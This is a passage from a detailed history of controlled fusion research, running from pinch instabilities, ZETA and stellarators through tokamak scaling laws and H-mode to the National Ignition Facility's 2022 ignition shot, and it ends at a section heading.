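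The kink instability starts with a slight bend. The magnetic field forms rings around the column, and a bend crowds the rings together on its inner side and spreads them apart on its outer side. The magnetic pressure is then higher on the inner side and bends the column further. Both disturbances grow in roughly the time a pressure wave takes to cross the plasma, about a microsecond for a column ten centimetres in radius at a million degrees. By early 1952 several laboratories had pinch machines, and the column broke up in all of them.

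There were two remedies. Coils around the tube could stiffen the column by adding a magnetic field along it, since a neck compresses these field lines and a bend stretches them. A metal wall close to the plasma would also help, because a column moving towards the wall induces currents in the metal that repel the column.

In a ring, the first remedy has a limit, which Martin Kruskal at Princeton and Vitaly Shafranov in Moscow found independently in the 1950s. The field from the coils runs the long way round the ring and the current's own field runs the short way, so together they make a helix. A kink that follows the same helix can shift the plasma without bending any field lines, and then nothing resists it. The ring is too short for the most dangerous kink of this kind if a field line goes the long way round more than once for each turn it makes the short way. For a ring of radius R, a plasma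 of radius a and a field B from the coils, that requires

I < 2πa²B / μ₀R.

The Kruskal-Shafranov limit caps the current in a pinch, which rules out the obvious improvement of raising it further. The limit also restricted stellarators, because Spitzer's team heated their plasmas with a current. A plasma conducts better as it gets hotter, so a capped current heats it less and less. A reactor therefore needs another way to heat the plasma to fusion temperatures.

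### ZETA

ZETA (Zero Energy Thermonuclear Assembly) was a pinch machine at Harwell with both remedies. Its aluminium ring had a bore of one metre and was more than three times the size of any earlier machine. ZETA drove up to 200,000 amperes through the plasma. Staying within the Kruskal-Shafranov limit at that current would have required a field of about a quarter of a tesla from the coils. The coils supplied less than the current's own field at the plasma's edge, which was only about 0.08 tesla. ZETA's designers relied on the wall, and on calculations by Marshall Rosenbluth and other American theorists which indicated that such a pinch could be stable.

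ZETA started up in August 1957, and its plasmas lasted milliseconds, about a thousand times longer than those in earlier pinches. On 30 August, running on deuterium, it produced about a million neutrons per pulse. Light from impurities in the plasma suggested a temperature of one to five million degrees, at which fusion should have produced about that many neutrons.

News leaked out during the autumn. On 11 November a minister told the House of Commons that the neutrons were probably thermonuclear, meaning that they came from fusion in a uniformly hot plasma, but might have another source (Hansard, 1957). The announcement came at a press conference on 24 January 1958, although IFP dates it to 1957. John Cockcroft, the director of Harwell, began by warning that nobody had proved where the neutrons came from. According to *Sixty years ago*, a history on ITER's website, four hundred reporters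 pressed him until he put his confidence at 90 percent. Thonemann, Butt and colleagues (1958) published the results the next day as *Controlled Release of Thermonuclear Energy*.

Some physicists already doubted it. Spitzer had visited ZETA and calculated that the machine could not heat the plasma to five million degrees in the time available. Stirling Colgate and two colleagues in California worked out the temperatures of several pinches from how well the plasma conducted electricity, and got about a tenth of what the neutrons implied. Physicists also knew of another way a pinch could produce neutrons. When a pinch goes unstable, it creates strong electric fields that accelerate a few nuclei to high speed, and these can fuse with slow ones even though the plasma as a whole is cold. The Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov had described such false signals in a lecture at Harwell in 1956.

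Basil Rose, who worked on a particle accelerator in the same hangar, settled the matter in February and March 1958. Nuclei in a hot plasma move in all directions, so the neutrons should have the same average energy in every direction. If fast nuclei are all travelling one way along the current, the neutrons that leave in that direction have more energy. Rose measured the neutrons with a cloud chamber, a detector that makes particle tracks visible, and found such a difference. When he had the operators reverse the current, the difference reversed too.

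Harwell withdrew the claim on 16 May 1958, less than four months after the press conference, and attributed at least 95 percent of the neutrons to causes other than heat. Three days later the prime minister told Parliament that useful power might need many more years of research (Hansard 1958). ZETA had fused deuterium, but by the wasteful method that Rutherford's group had used in 1934, in which fast nuclei strike slow ones. Time magazine's 1958 report describes this process and is closer to Rose's evidence than ITER's history, which states that the neutrons had nothing to do with deuterium fusion. Later measurements gave a temperature of only about 100,000 degrees for ZETA's electrons.

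### Declassification in 1958

Governments had kept most of this research secret, partly because a fusion machine might supply neutrons for making plutonium. Kurchatov's lecture showed that the Soviet Union was working on the same designs as Britain and the United States and had run into the same problems. All three countries released their work at a United Nations conference in Geneva in September 1958. Hammett notes that both sides of the Cold War had invented pinches, ring-shaped machines and "mirrors" (straight tubes with stronger magnetic fields at the ends to reflect particles back), while only one side had invented the stellarator.

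Secrecy had probably slowed progress, since each country had to learn for itself that neutrons from a plasma did not prove thermonuclear fusion. The comparison also showed that no country was ahead. Separate groups had thought of much the same machines within a few years of each other, and none could keep a plasma stable.

### Interchange and Bohm diffusion in the stellarators

A stellarator holds its plasma mainly with external coils, so it can avoid the worst kinks by keeping the current low. Its field lines still have to bend, however, and a particle following a curved line feels a centrifugal force towards the outside of the curve. Where that force points from the plasma towards the empty field beyond it, the plasma is like a heavy liquid resting on a light one. In what is called the interchange instability, a tube of plasma swaps places with a tube of empty field and releases energy,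 and each swap makes the next one easier. Hammett compares the instability to a pendulum balanced upside down and gives its growth time as √(L/g), where L is the distance over which the plasma's pressure falls away and g is the centrifugal acceleration. For a plasma the size of Model C's at a million degrees, the growth time is about three microseconds.

Edward Teller raised this danger with Spitzer's group. The group responded with helical coils, which make field lines at different depths twist at different rates, so two tubes cannot change places without bending. Model B-3, which started in 1958, used these coils. Stix, who built some of the Princeton machines, reports that they did not improve confinement at all. B-3 held its plasma for no more than a few tens of microseconds.

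It was leaking at about three times the rate given by a formula from wartime research. David Bohm and others at Berkeley had studied electric arcs in magnetic fields for separating uranium isotopes, and found that plasma crossed the field much faster than collisions could explain. Fluctuating electric fields in a plasma push particles sideways at a speed proportional to the electric field divided by the magnetic field. If the fluctuations are about as strong as the particles' own heat energy can support, the particles spread at a rate of roughly

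D = kT / 16eB,

where kT is the heat energy per particle and e the charge of an electron. The factor of 16 was a fit to measurements, with no theory behind it. The older, "classical" formula, which counts only collisions, makes the rate of spreading proportional to n/(B²√T). The difference matters most for confinement times:

| | Effect of doubling the field | Effect of raising the temperature tenfold |
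|---|---|---|
| Classical diffusion | 4 times longer | About 3 times longer |
| Bohm diffusion | 2 times longer | 10 times shorter |

A reactor has to be hot, so Bohm's rule is bad news. Take the plasma in Spitzer's first report. At 100 million degrees, kT is 8.6 keV, and in his field of 2 tesla

D = 8,600 / (16 × 2) ≈ 270 square metres per second.

A cylinder of plasma with radius a empties in about a²/5.8D. When a is half a metre, Bohm's rule gives a confinement time of 0.16 milliseconds. The classical formula gives about 100 seconds, some 600,000 times longer, in line with Spitzer's own estimates. Each centimetre of the plasma's length holds about 9,400 joules of heat, and under Bohm's rule it would lose heat at nearly 60 megawatts, 1,600 times the fusion power it produces. To ignite under Bohm's rule at the same density, temperature and field, the tube would have to be about 100 metres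 across.

Model C began running in 1961, on the schedule set ten years earlier. It was 12 metres around, with a plasma 5 to 7.5 centimetres in radius and a magnetic field of about 3.5 tesla. According to IFP, it reached about one million degrees, a hundredth of the temperature planned in 1951, and held its plasma for about a millisecond. Bohm's formula gives 0.3 to 0.6 milliseconds for those conditions. By 1969, radio-wave heating had raised the average temperature of its nuclei to about 4.6 million degrees, but the confinement time still varied with temperature and field as in Bohm's formula. The team suspected that flaws in the magnetic field were letting the plasma out, but when they traced the field with an electron beam, they found none large enough to explain the loss.

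### What better reasoning could have foreseen

Theorists could have found some of these problems without experiments. In March 1946 the physicist G. P. Thomson sent Rudolf Peierls a design for a fusion machine, and within weeks Peierls replied that its plasma would cancel the magnetic field meant to hold it. Thomson agreed and changed the design. By May, Peierls had also shown that a simple ring of coils cannot hold even a single particle. The equations for a conducting fluid in a magnetic field were available well before 1951, and the arguments for the sausage and kink instabilities take only a few lines each. Kruskal and his Princeton colleague Martin Schwarzschild published an analysis of the kink in 1954, two years after pinches had begun to break up, but a better theorist could have worked it out before anyone built a pinch. Better reasoning could also have prevented the ZETA announcement,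 since Spitzer and Colgate saw the problem from data that Harwell already had.

Warnings about confinement came early too. Peierls asked in 1946 whether electrons might escape much faster than simple theory implied, citing a physicist who had worked with Bohm. In 1948 Herbert Skinner, a senior physicist at Harwell, wrote that it would be "useless to do much further planning" until someone had dealt with the possibility of destructive oscillations. In his second report, dated eight days after his first, Spitzer cited Bohm's result and wrote of the stellarator that "almost any type of behavior would not be too surprising". In 1952 he considered driving a large current around a ring inside a strong external field, the principle of the tokamak. He rejected the idea, partly because he expected the current to cause oscillations.

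These men foresaw trouble but could not calculate how bad it would be, or which instabilities would matter in a given machine. Rosenbluth's calculations treated the plasma as a perfect conductor. A real plasma has slight electrical resistance, which allows further instabilities, and these may be why ZETA was so turbulent. In August 1960 the head of Britain's Atomic Energy Authority cancelled ZETA's successor, already under construction, on learning that its design made the same assumption. Researchers now knew about the new instabilities but not how to suppress them. After 1958, IFP writes, they deliberately turned from building machines to developing theory, and by the mid-1960s they still could not tell whether a plasma would stay confined long enough to be useful. Harold Furth, a plasma physicist, said that the machines people had designed by calculation "didn't work worth a damn" when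 they turned them on.

A superhuman theorist might have done much better, since the basic equations were not in doubt. But those equations are hard to solve for a turbulent plasma. Hammett shows a simulation from 2006 that took 12 hours on a supercomputer, and he still lists the plasma's edge as unfinished work. In 1951 the practical way to learn how fast a hot plasma leaks was to make one, and Spitzer knew which experiment to start with. Bohm's arcs might have leaked because the current that created them also disturbed them, so Spitzer's second report proposed testing plasmas made more gently, for example with light, but such experiments followed only years later.

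It would also have been a mistake to treat Bohm's formula as a law of nature. Bohm held that any plasma whose density varies across a magnetic field must be unstable, and the density of every magnetically confined plasma varies in this way. Someone who accepted his formula in 1951 would have predicted the failure of Model C almost exactly, but would also have concluded that no magnetic reactor of reasonable size could work. In 1968 Soviet physicists reported that a tokamak, T-3, held its plasma much better than the formula allows.

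## The tokamak from T-3 to JET: progress by measurement and scaling rules

Andrei Sakharov and Igor Tamm worked out the principle of the tokamak in 1950, while designing the Soviet hydrogen bomb. Shafranov, Bondarenko and Goncharov (2001), in *On the history of the research into controlled thermonuclear fusion*, trace the idea to a letter from Oleg Lavrentiev, an army sergeant on the island of Sakhalin, who proposed holding deuterium nuclei in place with electrically charged grids. Sakharov doubted that any grid could be both open enough and strong enough, and used a magnetic field instead.

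### How the two fields work together

In a tokamak, as in a ring-shaped pinch, a transformer drives a current through the plasma, but coils around the chamber add a field much stronger than the current's own. The two fields combine to form helical field lines, which also keep particles from drifting out of the plasma as they would in a simple ring of coils. A particle that drifts upward moves away from the plasma's centre while it is in the upper half, and back towards the centre while it is in the lower half. As the particle follows the helical field lines, it passes through both halves, so the drift cancels out.

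Physicists describe the twist of the field lines by the safety factor, q, the number of times a field line goes the long way round for each time it goes the short way. The Kruskal-Shafranov limit requires q to be above 1 at the plasma's edge. *Tokamaks*, from an online University of Texas physics text, puts the practical minimum at about 3, which makes the coils' field about nine times as strong as the current's. In ZETA, the coils' field was the weaker of the two. A kink in a tokamak has to bend these stiff field lines, which takes more energy than the kink releases. The twist also changes with depth, which hinders the interchange instability. This stability is expensive, because the coils' field accounts for most of the cost while the current's weaker field confines the plasma.

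Soviet physicists were slow to use their own theory. Vitaly Shafranov derived the limit in 1952, and he and a colleague tested it by lowering the current in a pinch from the usual 200,000 amperes to 50,000. The signs of instability vanished. Lev Artsimovich, who led the programme, saw no use for such a small current, so the two did not publish the result, and the first tokamak-like machine ran well above the limit. Its ceramic walls also evaporated and contaminated the plasma. Temperatures stayed between 10 and 30 electronvolts, a few hundred thousand degrees at most.

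Tokamak development nearly ended after the Geneva conference of 1958, when Igor Kurchatov urged the builders of T-3 to switch to a stellarator. Shafranov and Stanislav Braginskii persuaded them not to, arguing that a tokamak's chamber could be wider for its length and that its larger current would heat the plasma more.

### T-3 and the British measurement

At a conference in 1965, Artsimovich reported that his tokamaks held their plasma for almost ten times as long as Bohm's formula predicted. Lyman Spitzer, who summed up the experiments there, did not think this was enough to rule out the formula. In August 1968, at a conference near Novosibirsk, Artsimovich announced that electrons in T-3 and a smaller machine had exceeded 10 million degrees, with confinement for 10 to 20 milliseconds. Both figures were at least ten times what Princeton had reported for its stellarator.

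ITER's *August 1968*, which draws on the memories of people who were there, describes a heated argument between Artsimovich and Mel Gottlieb, director of the Princeton laboratory. Gottlieb suspected runaway electrons, a small number of electrons that an electric field has accelerated to very high speeds. They carry so much energy that they can make a cool plasma look hot.

Artsimovich invited British physicists from Culham to check the Soviet temperature measurements with a laser. Light scattered by a moving electron changes colour slightly, so the range of colours in the scattered light shows how widely the electrons' speeds vary, and hence their temperature. A few runaway electrons hardly affect the result. According to ITER's *Off to Russia with a thermometer*, the team took five tonnes of equipment to Moscow in the spring of 1969 and had used the laser on 88 plasmas by early August. *Measurement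 of the Electron Temperature by Thomson Scattering in Tokamak T3* (1969) gives temperatures from 0.1 to 1 keV, or about 1 to 12 million degrees, which agreed with the Soviet figures wherever the two could be compared. Princeton immediately decided to convert its stellarator into a tokamak, which matched T-3 six months later.

T-3 was still a long way from a reactor. Even if its best figures all applied to the fuel nuclei at once, the triple product would be

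3 × 10¹⁹ × 1 × 0.02 = 6 × 10¹⁷ keV seconds per cubic metre,

about one five-thousandth of the minimum for ignition. But it gave the laboratories a machine worth enlarging.

### What still went wrong

A tokamak suppresses the large instabilities but not the small ones. The plasma is hotter in the middle than at the edge, and this difference drives turbulence. When a ripple brings hotter and cooler plasma side by side, the hotter nuclei drift faster in the curved magnetic field, so charge builds up between the patches. The resulting electric field pushes the hot plasma outward and the cool plasma inward, and the ripple grows into an eddy. Once the temperature falls off more steeply than a critical rate, extra heating mostly produces stronger turbulence instead of a hotter plasma.

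The eddies are small, typically several times the radius of the circles that nuclei make around field lines. That radius is about 4 millimetres in simulations of ITER, whose plasma will have a radius of 2 metres. Eddies as wide as the plasma would cause losses at something like Bohm's rate. With small eddies, the losses are roughly that rate multiplied by the ratio of the circles' radius to the plasma's. This pattern, called gyro-Bohm scaling, favours large machines. At 10 keV in ITER's field, Bohm's formula gives a confinement time of 6 milliseconds, but ITER's designers expect one about 600 times longer.

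Pressure has a limit too. Physicists write it as beta, the plasma's average pressure as a percentage of the magnetic field's pressure. The Troyon limit is

beta < 2.8 × I / aB,

with the current I in millions of amperes, the plasma radius a in metres and the field B in teslas. ITER's 15 million amperes and 5.3 teslas give about 4 percent. The magnetic pressure is 110 atmospheres, so the plasma may reach a little over 4 before it starts to kink.

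The density limit was purely empirical. According to EUROfusion, the European research consortium, Martin Greenwald derived it in 1988 from observations of small machines. In units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, the limit is I/πa², where I is the plasma current in megaamperes and a is the plasma's minor radius in metres. This gives 1.2 for ITER. In 2022 physicists at EPFL, the Swiss Federal Institute of Technology in Lausanne, proposed a version in which the limit rises with heating power. According to EPFL's *A new law unchains fusion energy*, reactors can safely use more fuel than designers had assumed.

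Crossing any of these limits can cause a disruption, in which the plasma loses its heat within about a millisecond and its current soon afterwards. The collapsing current puts huge forces on the vessel and creates a strong electric field. Fast electrons collide less often than slow ones, so the field keeps accelerating some of them to nearly the speed of light. These are the runaway electrons that Gottlieb suspected in T-3. In a large machine they can multiply into a beam that melts part of the wall. A power plant could tolerate very few disruptions, and some groups now train machine-learning systems to help avoid them.

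### Fitting a scaling law

Nobody could calculate turbulent losses, so researchers measured them in many machines and looked for a pattern. The T-3 group began doing this in 1967 and found that confinement time rose in proportion to the plasma current, rose slowly with density, and did not depend on the coils' magnetic field. Classical theory and Bohm's formula both predicted that the field would have a strong effect, and some colleagues called the physicist in charge of the magnetic measurements incompetent. The group's rule later predicted the confinement time of a larger tokamak, T-10, almost perfectly.

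Modern scaling laws use the same idea with more data. The analyst assumes that the confinement time τ is a constant multiplied by powers of the machine's properties:

τ = C × x₁^α₁ × x₂^α₂ × …

Taking logarithms turns this into a straight-line relation,

log τ = log C + α₁ log x₁ + α₂ log x₂ + …,

and ordinary least squares finds the exponents that best fit the measurements. The law most used in designing ITER, known as IPB98(y,2), is

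τ = 0.0562 × I^0.93 × B^0.15 × n^0.41 × R^1.97 × P^−0.69 × (factors for the plasma's shape and the mass of its nuclei).

Here n is the density in units of 10¹⁹ per cubic metre, R is the radius of the ring in metres, and P is the heating power, in megawatts, that the plasma loses through its edge. Because the exponent on P is negative, doubling the heating raises the heat content by only 24 percent. The exponent on R means a ring twice as large holds its heat almost four times as long.

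To size ITER, start from a plasma typical of JET, the Joint European Torus in England, for which the law gives 0.47 seconds. The shape factors are nearly the same for both machines, so only five quantities matter:

| Quantity | JET plasma | ITER | Effect on confinement time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current (million amperes) | 3.5 | 15 | × 3.87 |
| Magnetic field (teslas) | 3.5 | 5.3 | × 1.06 |
| Density (10¹⁹ per cubic metre) | 7 | 10 | × 1.16 |
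| Ring radius (metres) | 2.96 | 6.2 | × 4.29 |
| Power lost (megawatts) | 20 | 87 | × 0.36 |

The factors multiply to about 7.4, so ITER should hold its heat for about 3.5 seconds. *Advanced scenarios for ITER operation* gives 3.7 seconds for the full calculation, with a standard error of 14 percent and a 95 percent range of plus or minus 28 percent.

That error in confinement time produces a proportionally larger error in fusion power, because fusion power rises roughly as the square of the plasma's heat content, and less fusion also means less self-heating. For a plasma designed for a Q of 10 with a fixed amount of outside heating, a simple estimate based on the scaling law gives a Q of about 6 if the confinement time is 14 percent shorter than expected, and about 16 if it is 14 percent longer. Over the 95 percent range, Q runs from a little under 4 to about 25.

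The quoted error is also valid only if the formula has the right form outside the range of the data. *On the extrapolation to ITER of discharges in present tokamaks* compares several scaling laws and finds that high pressure strongly reduces confinement in IPB98(y,2) but has little effect in the others. In ST40, a British machine, confinement time rose as the 2.3 power of the magnetic field up to 0.8 teslas and then nearly stopped rising, so no single exponent describes both ranges (cited in Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026, *Power-law-anchored residual learning for H-mode energy confinement time in tokamaks*).

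More flexible formulas do not remove the problem. Wang and colleagues trained neural networks on the international database of confinement measurements, then tested them on held-back plasmas with extreme currents, powers or sizes. One network did best within the range of its training data but gave severely unstable predictions for several of the held-back groups. It did much better when used only to correct a conventional power law. On plasmas that were extreme in any of five quantities, the combination accounted for 93 percent of the variation. But Wang and colleagues conclude that no such method makes up for kinds of machine or plasma missing from the data, and nobody has yet run a tokamak of ITER's size.

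### H-mode, a discovery by accident

By the late 1970s, tokamaks could heat nuclei to 7 keV with beams of fast neutral atoms, but confinement worsened as the heating power rose. The Max Planck Institute for Plasma Physics' *This discovery made ITER possible* (2022) compares this to heating a room while opening the windows. On 4 February 1982, during a routine series of beam-heating experiments on the institute's ASDEX tokamak near Munich, the plasma suddenly began holding its heat about twice as well.

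Many of the people in the control room thought something was wrong with the plasma. When Friedrich Wagner presented the result that summer, American colleagues told others that the measurements were mistaken. They questioned him for an hour at a meeting in Baltimore in September before accepting the result, and soon reproduced it on their own machines. Physicists now call the new state H-mode, for high confinement, and the old one L-mode.

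In H-mode, a thin layer at the edge of the plasma acts as insulation, with a temperature difference of several million degrees across it. Researchers first found H-mode on the ASDEX tokamak, partly because of the shape of its magnetic field, though no one had chosen that shape to produce an insulating layer. The field came to a point at the edge, where heat and waste could flow into a separate chamber called a divertor.

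The layer's drawback is that it builds up pressure until it bursts. These bursts, called edge-localised modes, throw heat at the wall. The institute expects them to carry 10 to 15 times as much energy in ITER as in its present machine, enough to melt the vessel wall. Distorting the magnetic field by about one part in a thousand can stop the bursts, but it shortens the confinement time by 10 to 20 percent. Another method lets the heat out in a continuous stream of small packets. The institute's *The edge decides* (2026) describes the first simulation to explain this from basic physics, and the simulated density and temperature agree with measurements without any adjustment.

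### Forty-four years without a theory of the threshold

H-mode appears only when the heating exceeds a threshold, and a machine with too little heating power never reaches it. Designers estimated the threshold with another fitted formula,

P = 0.0488 × n^0.717 × B^0.803 × S^0.941 megawatts,

where n is now in units of 10²⁰ per cubic metre and S is the plasma's surface area in square metres. This formula gives no reason for its exponents. It also fails at low density, where the threshold rises again, and it does not explain why reversing the magnetic field roughly doubles the power needed.

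In February 2026 the Max Planck group reported the first simulation in which H-mode emerged from basic physics. According to the institute's *When heat transport flips* (2026), simulating 50 milliseconds took a supercomputer a year. After 32 milliseconds of simulated time, the insulating layer formed within a tenth of a millisecond. The simulation reproduced the effects seen in ASDEX Upgrade, the institute's present tokamak, but not their measured size. In August the institute explained the effect of the magnetic field's direction. Edge turbulence creates flows that tear its own eddies apart, much more effectively in one field direction than in the other.

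De Lucca, Ricci and colleagues (2026), in *Theory for the power threshold of the L-H transition in tokamaks*, derived a formula from the same mechanism. They simulated a tokamak's edge and suddenly raised the heating by about 40 percent. With the field in the favourable direction, the confinement time doubled, then settled at about one and a half times its original value. Confinement did not improve with the field reversed until they raised the heating to about twice the original level. When they removed the average flow from the simulation, the strong losses returned at once.

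They then calculated when such a flow starts to grow. It does so once the pressure at the edge is high enough relative to the magnetic field, by an amount that depends on how often electrons collide. The flow weakens the turbulence, the edge gets hotter, and the flow grows further. At high density, collisions hinder this process, so denser plasmas need a hotter edge and more power. At low density, the inertia of the electrons matters instead, and denser plasmas need less power. The threshold therefore has a minimum in between. On the high-density side it is proportional to

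a × R^1.1 × B^0.6 × n^1.05,

with further factors for impurities, the twist of the field and the mass of the nuclei.

All of these exponents come from theory, but the overall constants come from a fit to experiments. The formula accounts for 87 percent of the variation in the international database, compared with 83 percent for the older formula. *Physical Review Letters* published the work in November 2026. The headline of one news report, *Physicists Finally Solve a 40-Year-Old Mystery About Fusion Plasma* (Lee, 2026), slightly overstates the result, because De Lucca and colleagues did not simulate the low-density side, and at high density their threshold falls more slowly with heavier nuclei than it does in experiments.

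For ITER, the model gives a minimum threshold of 43 megawatts, plus or minus 11, and ITER should have 73 megawatts of heating. The older formula gives about 58 megawatts for deuterium at the same density, or 47 for a D-T mixture if the threshold is inversely proportional to the mass of the nuclei. The new forecast is close to the old one, but there is now a better reason to trust it. SPARC, a compact tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, is less certain to reach its threshold, which the model puts at 26 megawatts, plus or minus 7, at full field. Its planned heating is 25 megawatts.

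### Do fusion's own products help or hurt?

The scaling laws come from plasmas heated almost entirely from outside. At a Q of 10, the helium nuclei from fusion supply twice as much heat as the external heaters. These nuclei also move fast enough to excite waves that travel along the magnetic field lines, and physicists have long worried that the waves would eject them before they gave up their energy to the plasma.

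Di Siena, Bañón Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *How Fusion-Born Alpha Particles Suppress Microturbulence in Burning Plasmas*, simulated the process for SPARC and ITER. Their simulations let turbulence, heating, and the plasma's temperature and density adjust to one another until all were steady. The helium nuclei excited only weak waves and spread out slightly, but the waves drove strong flows that broke up the turbulent eddies. As a result, the centre became hotter and denser and produced more fusion. Self-heating was up to 25 percent higher in SPARC and 18 percent higher in ITER than in simulations where the helium nuclei only supplied heat. With fixed outside heating, Q would rise by the same proportion.

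Hall, Howard and Rodriguez-Fernandez (2026), in *Impact of energetic alpha particles on core turbulence*, found a similar calming effect in simulations of ARC, the power plant planned to follow SPARC, but only in the inner half of the plasma. Di Siena and colleagues left out large-scale kinks, which can expel fast nuclei, and the build-up of helium, which dilutes the fuel. Including both would take up to ten times as much computing. No existing tokamak can test the result properly. In JET's 2023 record, the helium nuclei heated the plasma only about 7 percent as much as the external heaters did.

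### The record, and "extrapolated breakeven"

Two large tokamaks have run on substantial amounts of tritium: the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, and JET.

| Year | Machine | Fusion output | Scientific gain (Q) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | TFTR | 10.7 megawatts at peak | 0.27 |
| 1997 | JET | 16.1 megawatts at peak | 0.67 |
| 2021 | JET | 59 megajoules in about 5 seconds | 0.33 |
| 2023 | JET | 69 megajoules in about 5 seconds | 0.37 |

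The last figure, equal to 19 kilowatt-hours, is a record for energy but not for gain. It came from burning about 0.2 milligrams of fuel. Wurzel and Hsu point out that JET's later experiments were meant to produce longer pulses and rehearse ITER's operation, not to beat the 1997 gain.

No tokamak has released as much fusion energy as its heaters delivered. Some lists credit Japan's JT-60 with a gain of 1.25 in 1998, but that figure was calculated, because JT-60 never used tritium. Its team measured a deuterium plasma and calculated what an equally hot and dense D-T plasma would have released. Researchers call a calculated gain of 1 "extrapolated breakeven". The calculation is a fair way to compare machines, but it assumes that the plasma would behave the same with heavier nuclei and a new source of heat. It may also leave out the part of the heating that was still warming the plasma, which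 raises the gain calculated for a brief peak.

The triple product can be misleading when fuel is too hot, as well as when it is too cold. Wurzel and Hsu list TFTR as holding the tokamak record for triple product, set in 1996 by a plasma with nuclei above 40 keV, although JET has the highest gain. Above the optimum temperature of about 14 keV, further heating raises the triple product more than it helps fusion. At 40 keV, ignition requires a triple product nearly two and a half times the minimum.

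Between T-3 and the mid-1990s, triple products rose more than a thousandfold as each generation of tokamaks was larger and more strongly heated than the last. Then they levelled off. The scaling law largely explains why. Its power exponent makes extra heating a poor way to improve an existing machine, while increasing size and current is effective but expensive. The next step needed a ring about twice the radius of JET's. Governments cut fusion budgets and took decades to agree on that machine and build it. TFTR shut down in 1997 and JET in 2023, before any larger tokamak was ready to replace them.

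### Longer pulses and better stellarators

Recent records mostly concern how long a plasma lasts. A tokamak's transformer can drive the plasma current for only a limited time, so a plant that runs continuously needs another way to sustain the current. In January 2025 EAST, a Chinese tokamak with superconducting magnets, kept a plasma in H-mode for 1,066 seconds. The following month WEST, in France, held a plasma for 1,337 seconds with 2 megawatts of heating.

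Neither result raises any of Lawson's three quantities. The energy confinement time in these machines is a small fraction of a second, and the plasma lasts for many minutes only because the heaters keep replacing the heat it loses. The long runs test current drive, cooling and control, which a plant also needs. Another EAST result concerns density, which is one of Lawson's quantities. In January 2026 the EAST team reported stable plasmas at 1.3 to 1.65 times the Greenwald limit, after changing how they started the plasma and treated the walls. They have yet to combine this with the temperature and confinement of a reactor.

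MAST Upgrade is a British tokamak with a compact, nearly spherical plasma. In October 2025, its operators announced that small distortions of its magnetic field had completely stopped bursts at the plasma's edge. Stopping these bursts protects the wall but does not raise density, temperature or confinement time.

Stellarators have recovered from their early failures because designers can now use computers to shape the coils so that they reduce the losses. They need no large current in the plasma, so they can run continuously and largely avoid disruptions. In May 2025 Wendelstein 7-X, in Germany, held a high triple product (density times temperature times confinement time) for 43 seconds, longer than any tokamak had sustained such a value. It did this by firing frozen hydrogen pellets into the plasma to replenish it. But the plasma was at only 20 to 30 million degrees, well below the minimum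 ignition temperature for D-T fuel.

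## The National Ignition Facility: ignition in 2022 and the distance from there to electricity

The only controlled experiments that have released more fusion energy than their heating delivered used lasers rather than magnets, and all of them took place at the National Ignition Facility (NIF), a 192-beam laser at the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California. The US government built NIF for about $3.5 billion, mainly to study the physics of nuclear weapons without detonating them. Its target gain, the fusion energy released divided by the laser energy delivered, first exceeded 1 on 5 December 2022 and reached 4.13 in April 2025.

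### One shot, step by step

A shot starts as a pulse of laser light carrying about a billionth of a joule. According to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *The Future of Ignition* (2025), amplifiers raise it to 4 megajoules of infrared light within a few millionths of a second. Optics at the edge of the target chamber then convert the infrared into about 2 megajoules of ultraviolet, or a little over half a kilowatt-hour. The rest of the shot takes less than ten billionths of a second. The figures below are for the December 2022 shot and come mostly from *Achievement of Target Gain Larger than Unity in an Inertial Fusion Experiment* (Abu-Shawareb, 2024).

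1. The beams enter a hohlraum, a gold-lined uranium can 11 millimetres long, through holes in its two ends. They heat its inner wall to more than 3 million degrees, and the wall gives off X-rays.
2. A hollow diamond capsule 2.1 millimetres across hangs in the middle. Its inner surface carries a layer of frozen D-T fuel that weighs 0.22 milligrams. The X-rays blast material off the outside of the capsule, which drives the rest inward like a rocket, at nearly 400 kilometres per second.
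3. The gas at the centre heats up as the shell squeezes it, until its pressure brings the shell to a halt. By then this "hot spot" is at 4 to 6 keV (50 to 70 million degrees). The fuel around it is much cooler but 1,000 to 2,000 times denser than it was at the start.
4. Helium nuclei from the first fusion reactions stop inside the hot spot and heat it. If they heat it faster than it loses energy, the temperature climbs past 10 keV and the burn spreads into the dense fuel.
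5. The fuel blows itself apart. Most of the fusion took place within about 75 trillionths of a second, at a pressure of some 600 billion atmospheres, two and a half times the pressure at the centre of the Sun.

Designers judge how close a hot spot is to igniting by the quantity EP², where E is its internal energy and P its pressure. For a sphere of radius R, E is proportional to PR³, so

EP² ∝ (PR)³ ∝ (ρRT)³,

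because pressure is proportional to density ρ times temperature T. The product ρR, called the areal density, measures how much matter a helium nucleus has to cross before it escapes. It also sets how long the fuel holds together. EP² therefore combines the same ingredients as the Lawson criteria. In practice, the required nτ is about three times the simplest estimate for laser fusion, as Wurzel and Hsu calculate, partly because about half of the helium nuclei have yet to deposit their energy when the reaction peaks.

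### What spoils an implosion

A light fluid pushing on a heavy one is unstable, and the boundary between them breaks up into fingers. This is the Rayleigh-Taylor instability. It threatens an implosion twice, first when thin hot plasma drives the dense shell inward and again when the hot spot slows the shell down. Under a steady acceleration g, a small ripple of wavelength λ grows in time t by a factor of

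exp(t√(2πAg/λ)),

where A, the Atwood number, is the difference between the two densities divided by their sum. A shell that accelerates from rest over a distance d takes a time given by d = gt²/2, so the factor becomes

exp(√(4πAd/λ)).

The growth does not depend on the acceleration, so pushing harder does not help. For a ripple 0.1 millimetres long, accelerated over a distance of half a millimetre in the worst case of A = 1, the growth is exp(7.9), or about 2,800 times. Real ripples grow less because the X-rays strip away some of the rippled surface. Pits in the capsule's surface still matter, even though none in the December 2022 capsule was larger than three cubic micrometres, about the volume of a few bacteria. Flaws like these inject carbon and tungsten into the hot spot, which then radiates its heat away as X-rays.

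The implosion also has to be symmetrical. The shell travels about a millimetre to form a hot spot about 0.04 millimetres in radius. If one side travels 1 percent further than the other, the difference is a quarter of that radius, and part of the shell's energy goes into moving or distorting the hot spot instead of heating it.

Waves in the hohlraum's plasma can reflect laser light back towards the laser, which wastes energy and can damage the optics. They can also accelerate electrons that heat the fuel too early, which makes it harder to compress. The hohlraum's wall expands as it heats, and its plasma blocks the beams aimed at the middle of the hohlraum, so the capsule gets too little push around its waist. Operators correct for this by making the inner and outer beams differ in wavelength by about 0.03 percent, so that energy passes from one set to the other where they cross.

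### Predictions and results, 1972 to 2012

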